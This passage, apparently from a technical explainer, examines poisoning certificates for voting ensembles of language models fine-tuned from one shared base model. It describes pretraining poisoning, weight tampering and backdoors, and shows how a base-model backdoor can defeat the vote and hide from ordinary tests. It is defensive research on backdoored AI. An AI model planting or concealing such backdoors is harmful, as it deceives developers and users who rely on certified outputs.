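# Poisoning certificates for fine-tuned ensembles that share one pretrained model

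## How a vote among separately trained models yields a guarantee against poisoned data

A poisoning certificate is a proof that changing at most k training examples, in any way, cannot change a model's output on a given input. The usual way to get one for neural networks is to split the training data into non-overlapping parts, train a separate model on each part, and let the models vote. Each bad example is in only one part and can spoil only one vote, so a few bad examples cannot overturn a wide margin.

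This reasoning is clearest when every model is trained from scratch, but language models rarely are. Developers instead fine-tune a copy of one large pretrained model on each part of the data, so anyone who tampered with the pretrained model may influence every vote. How much protection the certificate gives then depends on whether a defect planted in the pretrained model survives fine-tuning and, if it does, how many votes it changes.

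### Pretraining, fine-tuning and poisoned data

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict hidden words or the continuation of a text, which requires no human labelling. The text comes from an enormous collection called the pretraining corpus, much of it scraped from the web. In fine-tuning, they continue training from the resulting weights on a far smaller set of examples of the intended job, such as customers' questions paired with good answers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many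 tasks.

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds bad examples to the training data or alters existing ones, and the developer then trains on them. Some attacks, such as those that swap labels, only make the model worse overall. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. It is harder to notice because the model performs as well as a clean one on every other input. In text, the trigger can be a specific token, a whole sentence or a style of writing, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences.

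An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing very few training examples. Bommasani and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Terzis, who mounted targeted attacks on models that match images to captions by modifying as few as two of 3 million training examples. Reviewers can't be sure of finding two bad examples among 3 million, and ordinary testing misses a behaviour that ordinary inputs don't trigger. A guarantee that doesn't depend on finding the bad examples is therefore appealing.

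### One voter for each part of the data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed the form of the vote that later work builds on. Their experiments used labelled images, but the construction does not depend on the kind of data.

The guarantee begins with a rule for splitting the training examples into a fixed number of parts, say 50. A hash function (any deterministic rule that turns an example into a whole number) assigns each example a number, and the remainder on dividing that number by 50 gives the part. Levine and Feizi used the sum of each image's pixel values. The rule need not be secret, because the proof holds even if an attacker knows it and crafts examples that land in whichever parts he likes. But the rule must depend only on the content of the example. If it went by position in the file instead, with line 1 in part 1, line 2 in part 2 and so on, an attacker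 who inserted a single line at the top would push every later example into the next part, and all 50 parts would change.

The developer then trains one model, called a voter, on each part. (Levine and Feizi call a voter a "base classifier", which is unrelated to the pretrained model that many people call a base model.) The proof requires that the same part always yield exactly the same voter. Training normally shuffles its examples and draws random numbers, so two runs on identical data give slightly different weights. To prevent this, Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part before training and use the part's number as the random seed.

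For each input, every voter produces an answer, and the answer with the most votes becomes the output. This is a plurality vote, so the winner doesn't need a majority. A fixed rule settles ties. A set of voters trained on disjoint parts of the training data and combined this way is a partition ensemble.

Older voting methods, such as bagging, give no comparable bound from so simple an argument because their models share training examples. Each model trains on its own random sample of the data, so one example can appear in many samples. Giving every model a random half of the dataset is a good choice for accuracy alone, but Levine and Feizi point out that a single poisoned example would then reach half of the ensemble.

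### From the vote gap to the certified radius

The winning answer receives $V_1$ votes and the runner-up receives $V_2$. The vote gap is the difference $V_1 - V_2$. An attacker can insert or delete k examples in total.

Each insertion or deletion alters the content of exactly one part. At most k parts therefore differ from what they were, and since an unchanged part yields an unchanged voter, at most k voters can answer differently. The proof makes no attempt to estimate what a poisoned voter will do. It grants the attacker complete control over each voter he touches. The worst he can do with k of them is to take votes away from the winner and hand them all to the runner-up, which leaves the winner with $V_1 - k$ and the runner-up with $V_2 + k$. Any other answer started with no more than $V_2$ votes and so cannot end above $V_2 + k$ either. The winner stays strictly ahead if

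$$V_1 - k > V_2 + k, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

The largest k that satisfies this condition is the certified radius for that input. The factor of two appears because a switched vote takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the rival.

If 44 of an ensemble's 50 voters give one answer to a question with no trigger and the other 6 all give a second answer, the gap is 38. The condition $2k + 1 \le 38$ allows k up to 18, so the certified radius is 18. After 18 hostile changes the count is at worst 26 to 24, and the answer holds. After 19 it could be 25 to 25, and the tie rule would decide. Levine and Feizi's exact formula accounts for the tie rule and gives 19 if the rule favours the original winner. A radius of 18 is safe under either rule.

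Levine and Feizi measure the size of an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned datasets, which is the number of examples found in one but not the other. Inserting or deleting an example counts as one change. Replacing an example counts as two, because it removes the old version from one part and adds the new version to what may well be a different part, so it can affect two voters. A radius of 18 therefore covers 18 inserted examples but only 9 replaced ones. Changing a label also counts as two, even though it affects only one voter if the hash that assigns examples to parts ignores labels.

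The developer can compute the radius without a clean dataset, because the proof relates any two datasets within k changes of each other and so applies to the data at hand, even if it is poisoned. If the votes from that data give a radius of 18 and the attacker made at most 18 changes, the ensemble would have given the same answer had the attacker changed nothing.

Each question gets its own vote and its own radius, including questions that contain a trigger. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that the guarantee extends to backdoor attacks if the trigger does not work on a model trained on unpoisoned data. Suppose the 50 voters receive a triggered question and again split 44 to 6. Undoing up to 18 changes to the training data would not change the answer, so 18 or fewer poisoned examples cannot have caused it.

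The radius is a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, and it holds for any attack method, including those not yet invented. The bound is pessimistic because two poisoned examples in the same part of the training data can change only one model's vote, and one example among hundreds will often change none.

### The price in data

The gap between the top two vote counts cannot exceed the number of models, so the certified radius cannot exceed half that number. Larger guarantees require more models, which leaves fewer training examples for each.

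Levine and Feizi's results show how much splitting the training data into more parts can weaken the voters. On MNIST, an easy set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, they trained 1,200 voters on about 50 images each. A single voter was right 77% of the time and the vote 96% of the time. For half of the test images, the ensemble was both correct and certified against 448 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs, 50 voters reached 56% accuracy individually and 70% together, and the certified radius for half of the test images was 9. Using 250 voters raised the maximum possible radius from 25 to 125 but lowered the radius for half of the images to 5, because the voters had become too weak to agree. With 1,000 voters, the ensemble was wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack.

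A language model trained from scratch on a few hundred sentences would not produce language. This is a strong reason to start each voter in a partition ensemble for text from a pretrained model, which already has general competence. Each voter then needs only a little task data, which leads to larger certified radii.

### Guarantees for generated text

Text complicates the vote because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each token depends on those before it, and two quite different sentences may be equally acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two properties. An output is *stable* against k changes if no k changes to the training data can alter it. It is *valid* against k changes if no k changes can make the ensemble produce a specific harmful output, named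 in advance. In the paper's example, a user asks how to clean a surface. Changing the first word of the answer from "You" to "To" breaks stability but does no harm, while getting the ensemble to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia breaks validity. The number of changes each property withstands, its radius, can differ widely. Suppose 50 votes on the next token split 20, 18 and 12 among three harmless words, with none for a harmful fourth. Capturing one voter can tie the top two words, so the stability radius is zero. The harmful word needs 13 captured voters to draw level with the leader, so validity holds against 12 changes. Earlier certificates did not make this distinction because it hardly matters for classifiers with only a few possible labels.

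### Where the shared model enters

Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment is a fair picture of how people build such ensembles for language. They took 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools, dealt them into 500 parts of 100, and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, on each part. All 500 voters began as the same model. Scaled down to the 50 voters of the running example, the whole pipeline looks like this:

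```
pretraining corpus
        |
        v
shared base model
        |
        +--> fine-tune on part 1  --> voter 1  --+
        +--> fine-tune on part 2  --> voter 2  --+
        |          ...                  ...      +--> vote --> answer
        +--> fine-tune on part 50 --> voter 50 --+
```

Every voter starts from the same pretrained model, the shared base model. Voter i is $A(B, P_i)$, where A is the fine-tuning procedure, B is the weights of the shared base model and $P_i$ is the voter's part of the fine-tuning data. The key step of the proof, that an unchanged part yields an unchanged voter, therefore also requires B to be unchanged. Levine and Feizi's theorem holds "for a fixed deterministic base classifier", and the starting weights are part of what is fixed. The proof compares two fine-tuning datasets under the same B, so the k in the certificate counts only changes to $P_1,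 \dots, P_{50}$, not changes to B or to the data used to pretrain it.

An attacker can act before fine-tuning in at least two ways. In pretraining poisoning, he plants documents in the pretraining corpus without touching the weights. In weight tampering, he alters the weights of a published model before others download it. The proof allowed one change to reach only one voter, but one planted document changes B, however slightly, and through B it can change all 50 voters. Weight tampering involves no training example, so the attack size that the certificate measures is zero. In the running example, the attacker needed 19 votes just to force a tie. Whether changing B would win him that many has to be tested by experiment, but nothing in the derivation rules it out. Bagging with overlapping samples had a milder form of this problem, since one example could reach half of the voters.

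Levine and Feizi met the same issue in a variant of their method that defends against an attacker who can change only labels. Each voter sees the labels of its own part of the data, but all voters use image features learned from the entire unlabelled dataset, so Levine and Feizi explicitly assume that this unlabelled data is trustworthy. The assumption adds no restriction in that threat model, because the attacker cannot change the images. A shared base language model calls for a similar premise, the clean-base assumption, which is that the base model carries no backdoor that matters for the task. But the base model's training data is a web-scale corpus that the ensemble's developer did not collect and often cannot inspect. Ghitu and Wicker limit their claims accordingly. In their experiments on preference data (pairs of replies with the better one marked), they describe the certificates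 as specific to manipulation of the preference dataset.

Engineers who build redundant systems have long called the underlying problem *common mode failure*. Electropedia (2014), the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, uses the term when two or more systems or components fail in the same manner because of a single event or cause.

For example, on May 5, 1983, a three-engined Lockheed L-1011 of Eastern Air Lines left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. According to *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the crew saw a warning of low oil pressure in one engine, shut it down and turned back. On the way, the other two engines lost oil pressure and flamed out. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine and landed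 on it. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* on the flight traces all three failures to a single mistake by mechanics, who had fitted the master chip detector, a small part of the lubrication system, to every engine without its O-ring seals.

Having three engines protects well against faults that strike one engine at a time, but it was of little use when someone repeated the same maintenance error on each. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes in general terms that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. In a partition ensemble of 50 voters, each poisoned fine-tuning example affects only one voter, so the vote protects against these examples to the extent the proof guarantees. A backdoor in the shared base model is present in every voter before fine-tuning starts, so the vote offers little protection against it.

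Bommasani and colleagues had already applied this thinking to pretrained models in 2021. Their report describes a foundation model that developers adapt to various applications as "a single point of failure for these applications". Their first example is data poisoning, in which malicious examples in the foundation model's training data might also affect all the adapted applications. They compare the foundation model's role in security to that of an operating system. The concern still applies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it.

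Both reports consider separate products built on the same model. In a partition ensemble, the problem arises within a single product, whose adapted copies are supposed to check one another. Bommasani and colleagues also noted that inheritance can help the defender. A provider who could somehow secure a foundation model against poisoning would pass that protection on to its customers' applications, and would typically have far more resources for the job than any one customer.

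## What a shared pretrained model adds to the certified radius

Developers accept the risk of a shared flaw because voters trained from scratch are usually too weak to give a useful guarantee. In Levine and Feizi's 1,000-voter ensemble for CIFAR-10, a single voter was right 23% of the time, and the ensemble was wrong on more than half of the images. If the wrong votes had been spread evenly over the other nine classes, the right class would have won by about 230 votes to 86, so weak voters presumably tend to make the same mistakes on hard images.

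In the label-flipping variant of the method, each voter is a linear classifier on top of shared image features. With the same 1,000 parts, the accuracy of a single voter rose from 23% to 76% and that of the ensemble from 45% to 89%. For half of the test images, the ensemble was both correct and certified against 392 changed labels. With 50 voters, the median radius was 25, the maximum possible. Fifty voters trained from scratch could withstand 9 insertions or deletions, but the new radii count only changed labels, so the accuracies of the two approaches are directly comparable and the radii are not.

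### An image encoder trained on 400 million captions

*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) measured the same effect with a much larger shared model, OpenAI's image encoder CLIP. CLIP turns a picture into 1,024 numbers that describe its content. OpenAI had trained it to match 400 million images from the public internet with their captions. The paper's main test was STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes with only 5,000 labelled training images.

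They compared three kinds of voter: a linear classifier on raw pixel values, the standard image network ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and a linear classifier on CLIP's output.

Liu and colleagues combined 1,000 voters by bagging, so the training samples overlapped and the simple vote count for disjoint parts does not apply. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) had proved a guarantee for bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. If an attacker poisons 10 of the 5,000 images and each voter draws 50 at random, about 9.5% of the voters will draw at least one poisoned image. The winning answer is safe if its lead, as a share of the votes, is more than roughly twice that. Because the method estimates the vote shares from a finite number of voters, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Liu and colleagues set at one in a thousand. A modified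 image counts as one change here, not two.

On STL10, the ensemble of linear classifiers had an accuracy of 0.352, the ensemble of networks trained from scratch 0.559, and the ensemble built on CLIP 0.979. The introduction to the paper gives the average certified size (the number of poisoned examples that the answer provably survives, averaged over the correctly classified test images) as 1.3, 2.8 and 68.8. The detailed results give 3.7, 5.0 and 70.3 for the same three accuracies. The two sets disagree, but in either one CLIP made the certified size at least 14 times as large as training from scratch did. The detailed results for all three of their datasets, with accuracy first and average certified size second, are:

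| Dataset | Linear classifier on pixels | Network trained from scratch | Linear classifier on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (10 classes, 5,000 training images) | 35.2%, 3.7 | 55.9%, 5.0 | 97.9%, 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes, 50,000 training images) | 35.8%, 21.2 | 56.6%, 20.7 | 90.7%, 359.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes, 100,000 training images) | 7.1%, 0.001 | 7.2%, 0.06 | 62.9%, 19.5 |

CLIP also greatly reduced the accuracy lost to certification. A single ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached 95.3% accuracy, and certification by bagging without CLIP lowered that by 39 points. With CLIP the loss was about 5 points, and on STL10 it was less than one. Liu and colleagues attribute both gains to the individual voters, which are far more accurate on a small sample when they start from good features.

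When all 1,000 voters shared one encoder and differed only in a final layer, the average certified size on STL10 was 70.3. Letting each voter fine-tune its own copy of the whole encoder raised this only to 71.0, but increased the space the voters took up from 22 megabytes to about 338 gigabytes. Sharing the encoder therefore saves a lot of space with little loss in certified size.

Liu and colleagues also tested backdoors, using a white patch of two by two pixels in the corner of each test image as the trigger. The average certified size was 69.9, almost the same as without the patch. They attribute this to the patch being so small that a voter very probably gives the same answer with and without it. That explanation holds if CLIP never learned to treat the patch as special, which they assume by having OpenAI pretrain the encoder in a setting with no attacker. They acknowledge that attackers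 can poison or backdoor pretrained encoders too, but call the encoder's own security "beyond the scope" of the work. They also state that the certified size does not account for the data used to pretrain CLIP, so the STL10 certificate covers changes to the 5,000 labelled images but not to the 400 million captioned ones. Carlini and Terzis succeeded in poisoning this kind of image-and-caption model.

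*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers that learn a new task from a few labelled examples. The method doesn't use voting. It uses CLIP or a similar model to compare a test image with each class's examples and with the class's name, and it drops the most extreme distances to the examples so that a few poisoned ones can't dominate. As in the older work, the attacker can alter only the examples. He knows everything about the model and the data, but he can't change the representation of the class name, which comes from the pretrained model alone. On Tiered-ImageNet, with three poisoned examples, the method was correct and certified on 92% of test images, against 70% for an earlier method that ignored the class names. Here too, the method that relied more on the pretrained model had the larger guarantee.

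### Tool calls and chat replies

Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment depended even more heavily on the shared base model, since each of its 500 voters received only 100 examples. The examples covered 150 software tools. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones, so each voter consisted of the unchanged base model plus its own small adapter.

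The certificate covered validity, and it counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's own answer as harmful. The radius is the smallest number of changes that might succeed, one more than the number the answer provably survives. The median radius was 249, and the maximum for 500 voters is 250. An attacker would therefore have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, about 0.5%, to replace the median tool call with another valid one. A radius that high requires all but two or three of the 500 voters to make the same call.

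The fine-tuned system called the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. The certified radius does not depend on whether the answer is right, so if nearly all 500 voters made the same wrong call, that call would be certified as strongly as a correct one.

In their experiments on preference data, they split the pairs of replies into 20 parts and trained 20 voters from each of three open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. With 20 voters, the guarantee can cover at most 9 changes, and only when at least 19 voters choose the same token. A plain vote certified the first token of the reply as stable against one change for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. Against 9 changes, the share fell to 46% for OLMo, 23% for Qwen and 10% for Gemma. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised these figures to between 42% and 62%.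 On average, the plain vote certified only about six tokens of a reply against one change, and half a token or less against nine.

Validity was easier to certify. The target was the more helpful but potentially unsafe reply in each pair. At one change, the ensembles of all three models were certified on every prompt against starting that reply. At nine changes, they were certified on 26% to 55% of prompts. Ghitu and Wicker also considered an attacker who must spread a budget of nine changes over a batch of prompts. Against this attacker, the certified share of prompts stayed above 92% for every model.

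The attacker in Ghitu and Wicker's threat model knows the architecture, the data and the training settings, and can rewrite both the inputs and the labels of the examples he changes, but his budget covers only changes to the fine-tuning dataset. They note that weight poisoning can compromise a model without any change to data, but their certificates do not address it. They treat triggers as a possible result of poisoned training data, give the attacker no other way to plant them, and list triggered backdoors among the open problems in their closing statement. The attack they ran also poisoned only the preference data.

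### When fine-tuning changes little or nothing

Running 500 voters one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. To reduce this time, Ghitu and Wicker froze the first 13 of the model's 16 layers and trained only the last three. Voters with identical early layers can share that part of the computation, which made answers up to 5.9 times faster.

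These voters agreed less than the fully fine-tuned ones, even though they had more in common. The median radius fell from 249 to 163, and accuracy from 67% to 54%. This is probably because three layers were too few to learn the task well from 100 examples, which left the voters' predictions uncertain enough that small differences in their data led them to choose different tools. Liu and colleagues lost almost nothing by freezing all of CLIP, but CLIP's features already separated their photographs well, whereas OLMo without fine-tuning picked the right tool only 40% of the time.

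Now suppose that fine-tuning has no effect at all. Every voter is an exact copy of the shared base model, and if each gives its most likely answer, all of them give the same one. In the running example of 50 voters, the vote is 50 to 0. The condition $2k + 1 \le 50$ then allows k up to 24, which is the largest certified radius that 50 voters can have without help from the tie rule. For Ghitu and Wicker's 500 voters, the equivalent figure in their units is 250. The last row below is this calculation, and the rest are their measurements:

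| Layers that each voter trains | Correct tool calls | Median radius |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 67% | 249 |
| The last 3 | 54% | 163 |
| None | 40% | 250 |

Accuracy falls at each step, while the radius drops and then climbs to its maximum. The certificate in the last row is correct, since an attacker can't poison these voters through fine-tuning data that has no effect on them. But all 500 voters are now the same model, so the ensemble has the largest possible radius on every question, including the 60% it gets wrong.

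Levine and Feizi deliberately built something close to this limit. To tell handwritten ones from sevens, they sorted 13,007 unlabelled images into two clusters and gave each voter a single labelled image. From one label, a voter can learn only which cluster to call "one" and which to call "seven". The clustering, which all the voters share, separates the digits. The ensemble was right on 95.5% of test images, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 changed labels, almost 46% of the total. That is an excellent result against an attacker who can change only labels, but it doesn't cover one who can add images and so move the clusters.

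Voters can also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Levine and Feizi normally give each voter a different random seed so that the voters' errors are less alike. When they gave all the voters the same seed on MNIST, in the version with shared features, the median radius rose slightly, from 485 to 501 with 1,200 voters and from 645 to 663 with 3,000. The accuracy of the vote fell from 95.6% to 94.5% with 1,200 voters and from 93.9% to 91.6% with 3,000. On their other datasets, the seed made no consistent difference.

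In their preference experiments, Ghitu and Wicker certified replies in blocks of five tokens and found that later blocks often had larger radii than earlier ones. The voters tended to fall back on a standard apology or refusal, which made them agree. The effect was stronger when each voter had less data. This suggests that some of the agreement came from the pretrained model, though the experiment does not separate its influence from that of fine-tuning.

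This does not make the radius of 249 for tool calls meaningless. Accuracy rose by 27 points, so fine-tuning turned a wrong call into a right one in at least 27% of the test cases, which an ensemble of unchanged copies could not have done. The voters clearly learned something from the fine-tuning data, and learned it consistently across 500 separate parts. But the radius measures only how far the voters agree, so it cannot be used to tell how much of their agreement on a particular question came from that data and how much was there before.

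*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources by comparing each fine-tuned model with the base model, though its method provides no certificate. The method fine-tunes one copy of a base model on each supplier's data, combines the copies' predictions token by token, and trains a fresh model on the resulting text. One of its rules for combining predictions keeps a change only if every copy moved in the same direction from the base model. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.60, and three fine-tuned copies give it 0.60, 0.64 and 0.57. If the token is the favourite of all three, a plurality vote counts it as unanimous. But the copies did not all move in the same direction from the base model, so the rule restores the probability of 0.60.

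In one experiment, the data from two suppliers both taught the model to end replies with a joke, and each supplier's data also carried a hidden preference for a different animal. The final model kept the joke in 86% of replies and named the two animals only 0.55 percentage points more often than the base model did. Narang and colleagues still warn that "agreement measures support, not correctness", and that an unwanted behaviour can survive if enough of the suppliers' data reinforces it. Their rule also relies on a sound base model, because it falls back on that model when the copies disagree. The base model in their experiments showed little of the unwanted behaviour, but if it had carried a backdoor, the rule would have restored it.

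## What the certificate still proves when the base model is poisoned

A poisoning certificate remains valid when the shared base model has a backdoor, because the proof holds for every base model. A developer who computes a radius of 18 on top of a tampered model can therefore rely on it. But that radius counts only changes to her fine-tuning data and provides no information about the tampering.

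### The theorem with the base model written out

Let D be the fine-tuning dataset, with parts $P_1(D), \dots, P_{50}(D)$. As before, B is the weights of the shared base model and A the fine-tuning procedure, so voter i is $A(B, P_i(D))$. Write $F(x; D, B)$ for the answer that wins the vote on input x. The theorem then reads:

> Let B be any base model. Suppose that on input x the winning answer of the ensemble built from D and B leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes. Then $F(x; D', B) = F(x; D, B)$ for every dataset D′ that differs from D by at most k insertions or deletions.

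The proof has three steps:

1. The content of an inserted or deleted example determines which single part it belongs to. So $P_i(D') = P_i(D)$ for all but at most k of the parts. B does not appear in this step.
2. Where the parts are equal, $A(B, P_i(D')) = A(B, P_i(D))$, because A is deterministic and receives the same two inputs. B appears on both sides, and the step requires only that it is the same B.
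3. At most k voters therefore change their answers, and a lead of 2k + 1 votes survives that. This step only counts votes, so B does not appear in it.

The proof holds even if an attacker chose every weight in B, because no step in it depends on where B came from.

The published theorems are just as general. Levine and Feizi's theorem covers any fixed deterministic voter, and *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* proves that its certified size is the largest possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. The starting weights are part of that algorithm, so the proofs hold for any starting weights and cannot be used to conclude anything about them.

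In *FCert*, Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) classify an image by using a pretrained model g, such as CLIP, to compare it with a few labelled examples of each class. They write the prediction as $M(x; D, g)$, then drop the g "for simplicity reasons". Their attacker knows every weight of g but can change only the labelled examples, and they assume that a trusted party such as OpenAI, Meta or Google pretrained the model. In their default test, which has five classes with five examples each, the certificate can cover at most two poisoned examples per class. One of the models they tested, Meta's DINOv2, learned from 142 million images, and the certificate holds all of those images fixed.

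Let B* be the base model after an attacker has planted a backdoor in it. There are then four ensembles to consider:

| | Original fine-tuning data D | Data with at most k changes, D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean base model B | $F(x; D, B)$ | $F(x; D', B)$ |
| Poisoned base model B* | $F(x; D, B^*)$ | $F(x; D', B^*)$ |

The theorem guarantees that the two entries in a row are equal if the vote gap is wide enough, but it does not relate one row to the other. A developer who has downloaded a poisoned model is in the lower row, so she cannot use the theorem to determine whether her ensemble gives the same answer as the one at the top left.

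The theorem links poisoned fine-tuning data to the clean dataset if the two are within k changes of each other. It does not link the poisoned base model B* to the clean model B, even if their weights are almost identical.

### A certified radius for the attacker's answer

Suppose that the base model in the running example has a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, and that on a question with the trigger, 47 of the 50 voters give the attacker's answer and 3 give the correct one. This split is hypothetical, and whether real votes would follow it has to be tested by experiment. The gap is 44, and $2k + 1 \le 44$ allows k up to 21. The certified radius for the attacker's answer is therefore 21, which is larger than the 18 for an ordinary question that splits 44 to 6.

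Here the certificate protects the attacker's answer. Suppose the developer learns about the trigger and tries to repair the ensemble by adding fine-tuning examples that pair the triggered question with the correct answer. The theorem applies to her changes just as it would to an attacker's. If she adds up to 21 examples, the attacker's answer still wins, however well she writes them and whichever parts they go into. Replacing an example counts as two changes, so replacing 10 examples can't change the winning answer either. If she added 22 examples, each in a different part, and each changed that part's vote to the correct answer, the vote would be tied at 25 to 25. With 23, the correct answer would win by 26 to 24.

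The certificate rules out any repair that reaches fewer than 22 of the 50 parts, but it does not show that the backdoor is permanent. The developer can add as many examples as she likes. If she writes 2,000 corrective ones, about 40 for each part, the theorem guarantees nothing about the outcome. She can also switch to a different base model.

Sharper certificates rule out larger repairs as well. The vote-counting argument assumes that one bad example is enough to change the answer of the voter trained on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the smallest number of changed labels that would move each voter to each of the other answers. It then finds the fewest changes that would overturn the vote, which is a form of the knapsack problem. On CIFAR-10, in a calculation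 that treats each voter as an infinitely wide neural network, 10 voters withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels at the median than 1,000 voters certified by counting votes.

This would also strengthen the certificate for the attacker's answer. Suppose each of the 47 voters needed five corrected labels before it switched to the right answer. Forcing a tie would mean switching 22 voters, which would take 110 corrected labels, so the attacker's answer would be certified against 109 corrections instead of 21.

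The radius can still help someone investigating a suspicious answer. But the guarantee against backdoors that Wang and Feizi described does not apply here, because it requires a trigger that does not work on a model trained on unpoisoned data. When the backdoor is in the base model, the trigger can work even if the fine-tuning data is clean.

But the theorem still applies, and it narrows down the possible causes. After a vote of 47 to 3 on the triggered question, the developer knows that 21 or fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples cannot have caused the answer. Either the fine-tuning data contains at least 22 poisoned examples, or the cause is something that all the voters share, such as the base model or the fine-tuning code.

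### Attacks on the base model and the fine-tuning data together

An attacker may be able to do both, changing B to B* and D to D′. The combined effect splits into two steps:

$$F(x; D, B) \;\longrightarrow\; F(x; D, B^*) \;\longrightarrow\; F(x; D', B^*)$$

The first step changes only the base model, which could change the answers of any number of the 50 voters. The second step changes only the data, so the certified radius applies, provided the developer computes it from the votes of the ensemble built on B*.

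Poisoning the base model can greatly reduce the number of fine-tuning examples an attacker needs to poison. Suppose that with a clean base model, the ensemble votes 44 to 6 for the correct answer to a triggered question, and all 6 other votes go to the answer the attacker wants. He would need to change 19 votes through the fine-tuning data to force a tie and 20 to win. Now suppose he also plants a backdoor in the base model that moves 12 votes to his side, which is not enough to win by itself. The split becomes 32 to 18 and the radius falls to 6. Seven poisoned examples could now produce a tie, and eight could win the vote 26 to 24.

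A developer who had the triggered question could count the votes and see the smaller radius, but one who tested only ordinary questions would see the usual 44 to 6 vote.

Reversing the order of the steps doesn't remove the problem. The data then changes first, within the radius for the clean base model B, but the base model still changes afterward without any bound. This order is also less useful to the developer, because she has only B* and can't compute a radius for B.

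The proof does cover one kind of collusion, in which an attacker tampers with the base model so that it learns far too readily from certain examples, and a single poisoned one is enough to take over the voter trained on it. The vote-counting argument already assumes that every poisoned example can do this, so no base model can make the examples more dangerous than the proof assumes. A sharper certificate would lose this protection if it used measurements of the voters' resistance to poisoning from a different, clean base model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this by calculating the resistance of the same voters that take part in the vote.

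### Why tests on ordinary inputs look the same

The ensemble gives the attacker's answer to the triggered question with no changes, so the validity radius, as Ghitu and Wicker count it, is zero. The same answer is stable against 21 changes, so it looks very secure if only stability is considered.

A validity check on the triggered question would therefore reveal the backdoor. The developer can list harmful outputs in advance, but she doesn't know the trigger, so she has no reason to check that question. Without the trigger, the vote on the same question is 44 to 6, and the attacker's answer has no votes. The attacker would have to capture 22 voters to tie, so validity holds against 21 changes. The developer would get this correct result even if every voter had a backdoor.

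Ghitu and Wicker's validity tests were strict in one respect, because they assumed the ensemble had already produced the opening tokens of the unsafe reply. But the prompts came from the dataset. If one of the three pretrained models had a backdoor that had no effect without its trigger, and the trigger was missing from these prompts, every result would have been the same.

Averages over a test set have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues define *certified accuracy* at T changes as the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified size of at least T. If an ensemble built on B and another built on B* give identical votes on every input without the trigger, and each gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary questions right with a certified size of at least 10, then certified accuracy at 10 changes is 90% for both. Any other statistic computed from these votes will also be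 equal. So high certified accuracy on ordinary test data is no evidence that the base model is clean. A real backdoor might disturb a few ordinary votes, but the developer has no clean ensemble to compare them with.

Some measures would not reveal the backdoor even if the test set included the trigger. A backdoor that made the voters agree would improve Ghitu and Wicker's score for first-token stability. The average certified size that Liu and colleagues report leaves out the images that the ensemble gets wrong. If a backdoor caused errors on 950 of 1,000 triggered images, the average would come from the other 50 and might still look good. Accuracy on triggered images would reveal these errors, but Liu and colleagues measure accuracy only on images without the patch. Certified accuracy is better here because it counts every wrong answer as a failure, whatever its radius.

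A comparison with a "clean" model can also hide the problem. Ghitu and Wicker tested their ensemble against a backdoor, which they planted by altering about 10% of the preference data used for fine-tuning. The backdoor was meant to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with a particular everyday question. They measured attack success as the frequency of the subject in replies to triggered prompts, minus its frequency for a baseline model trained the same way on clean data. Attack success was lower for the ensemble of 20 voters than for a single model in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature. The highest rate for a single model was 48.9%, which the ensemble reduced to 5.7%.

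That is encouraging evidence about poisoned preference data, and it goes well beyond the certificate, which could cover at most nine changes. But the baseline starts from the same pretrained model. If a backdoor in that model caused the mentions, and the baseline answered the same triggered prompts, both frequencies would be high and subtracting one from the other would cancel them out. The measured success rate could then be close to zero even if the backdoor worked every time.

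### When the base model depends on the fine-tuning data

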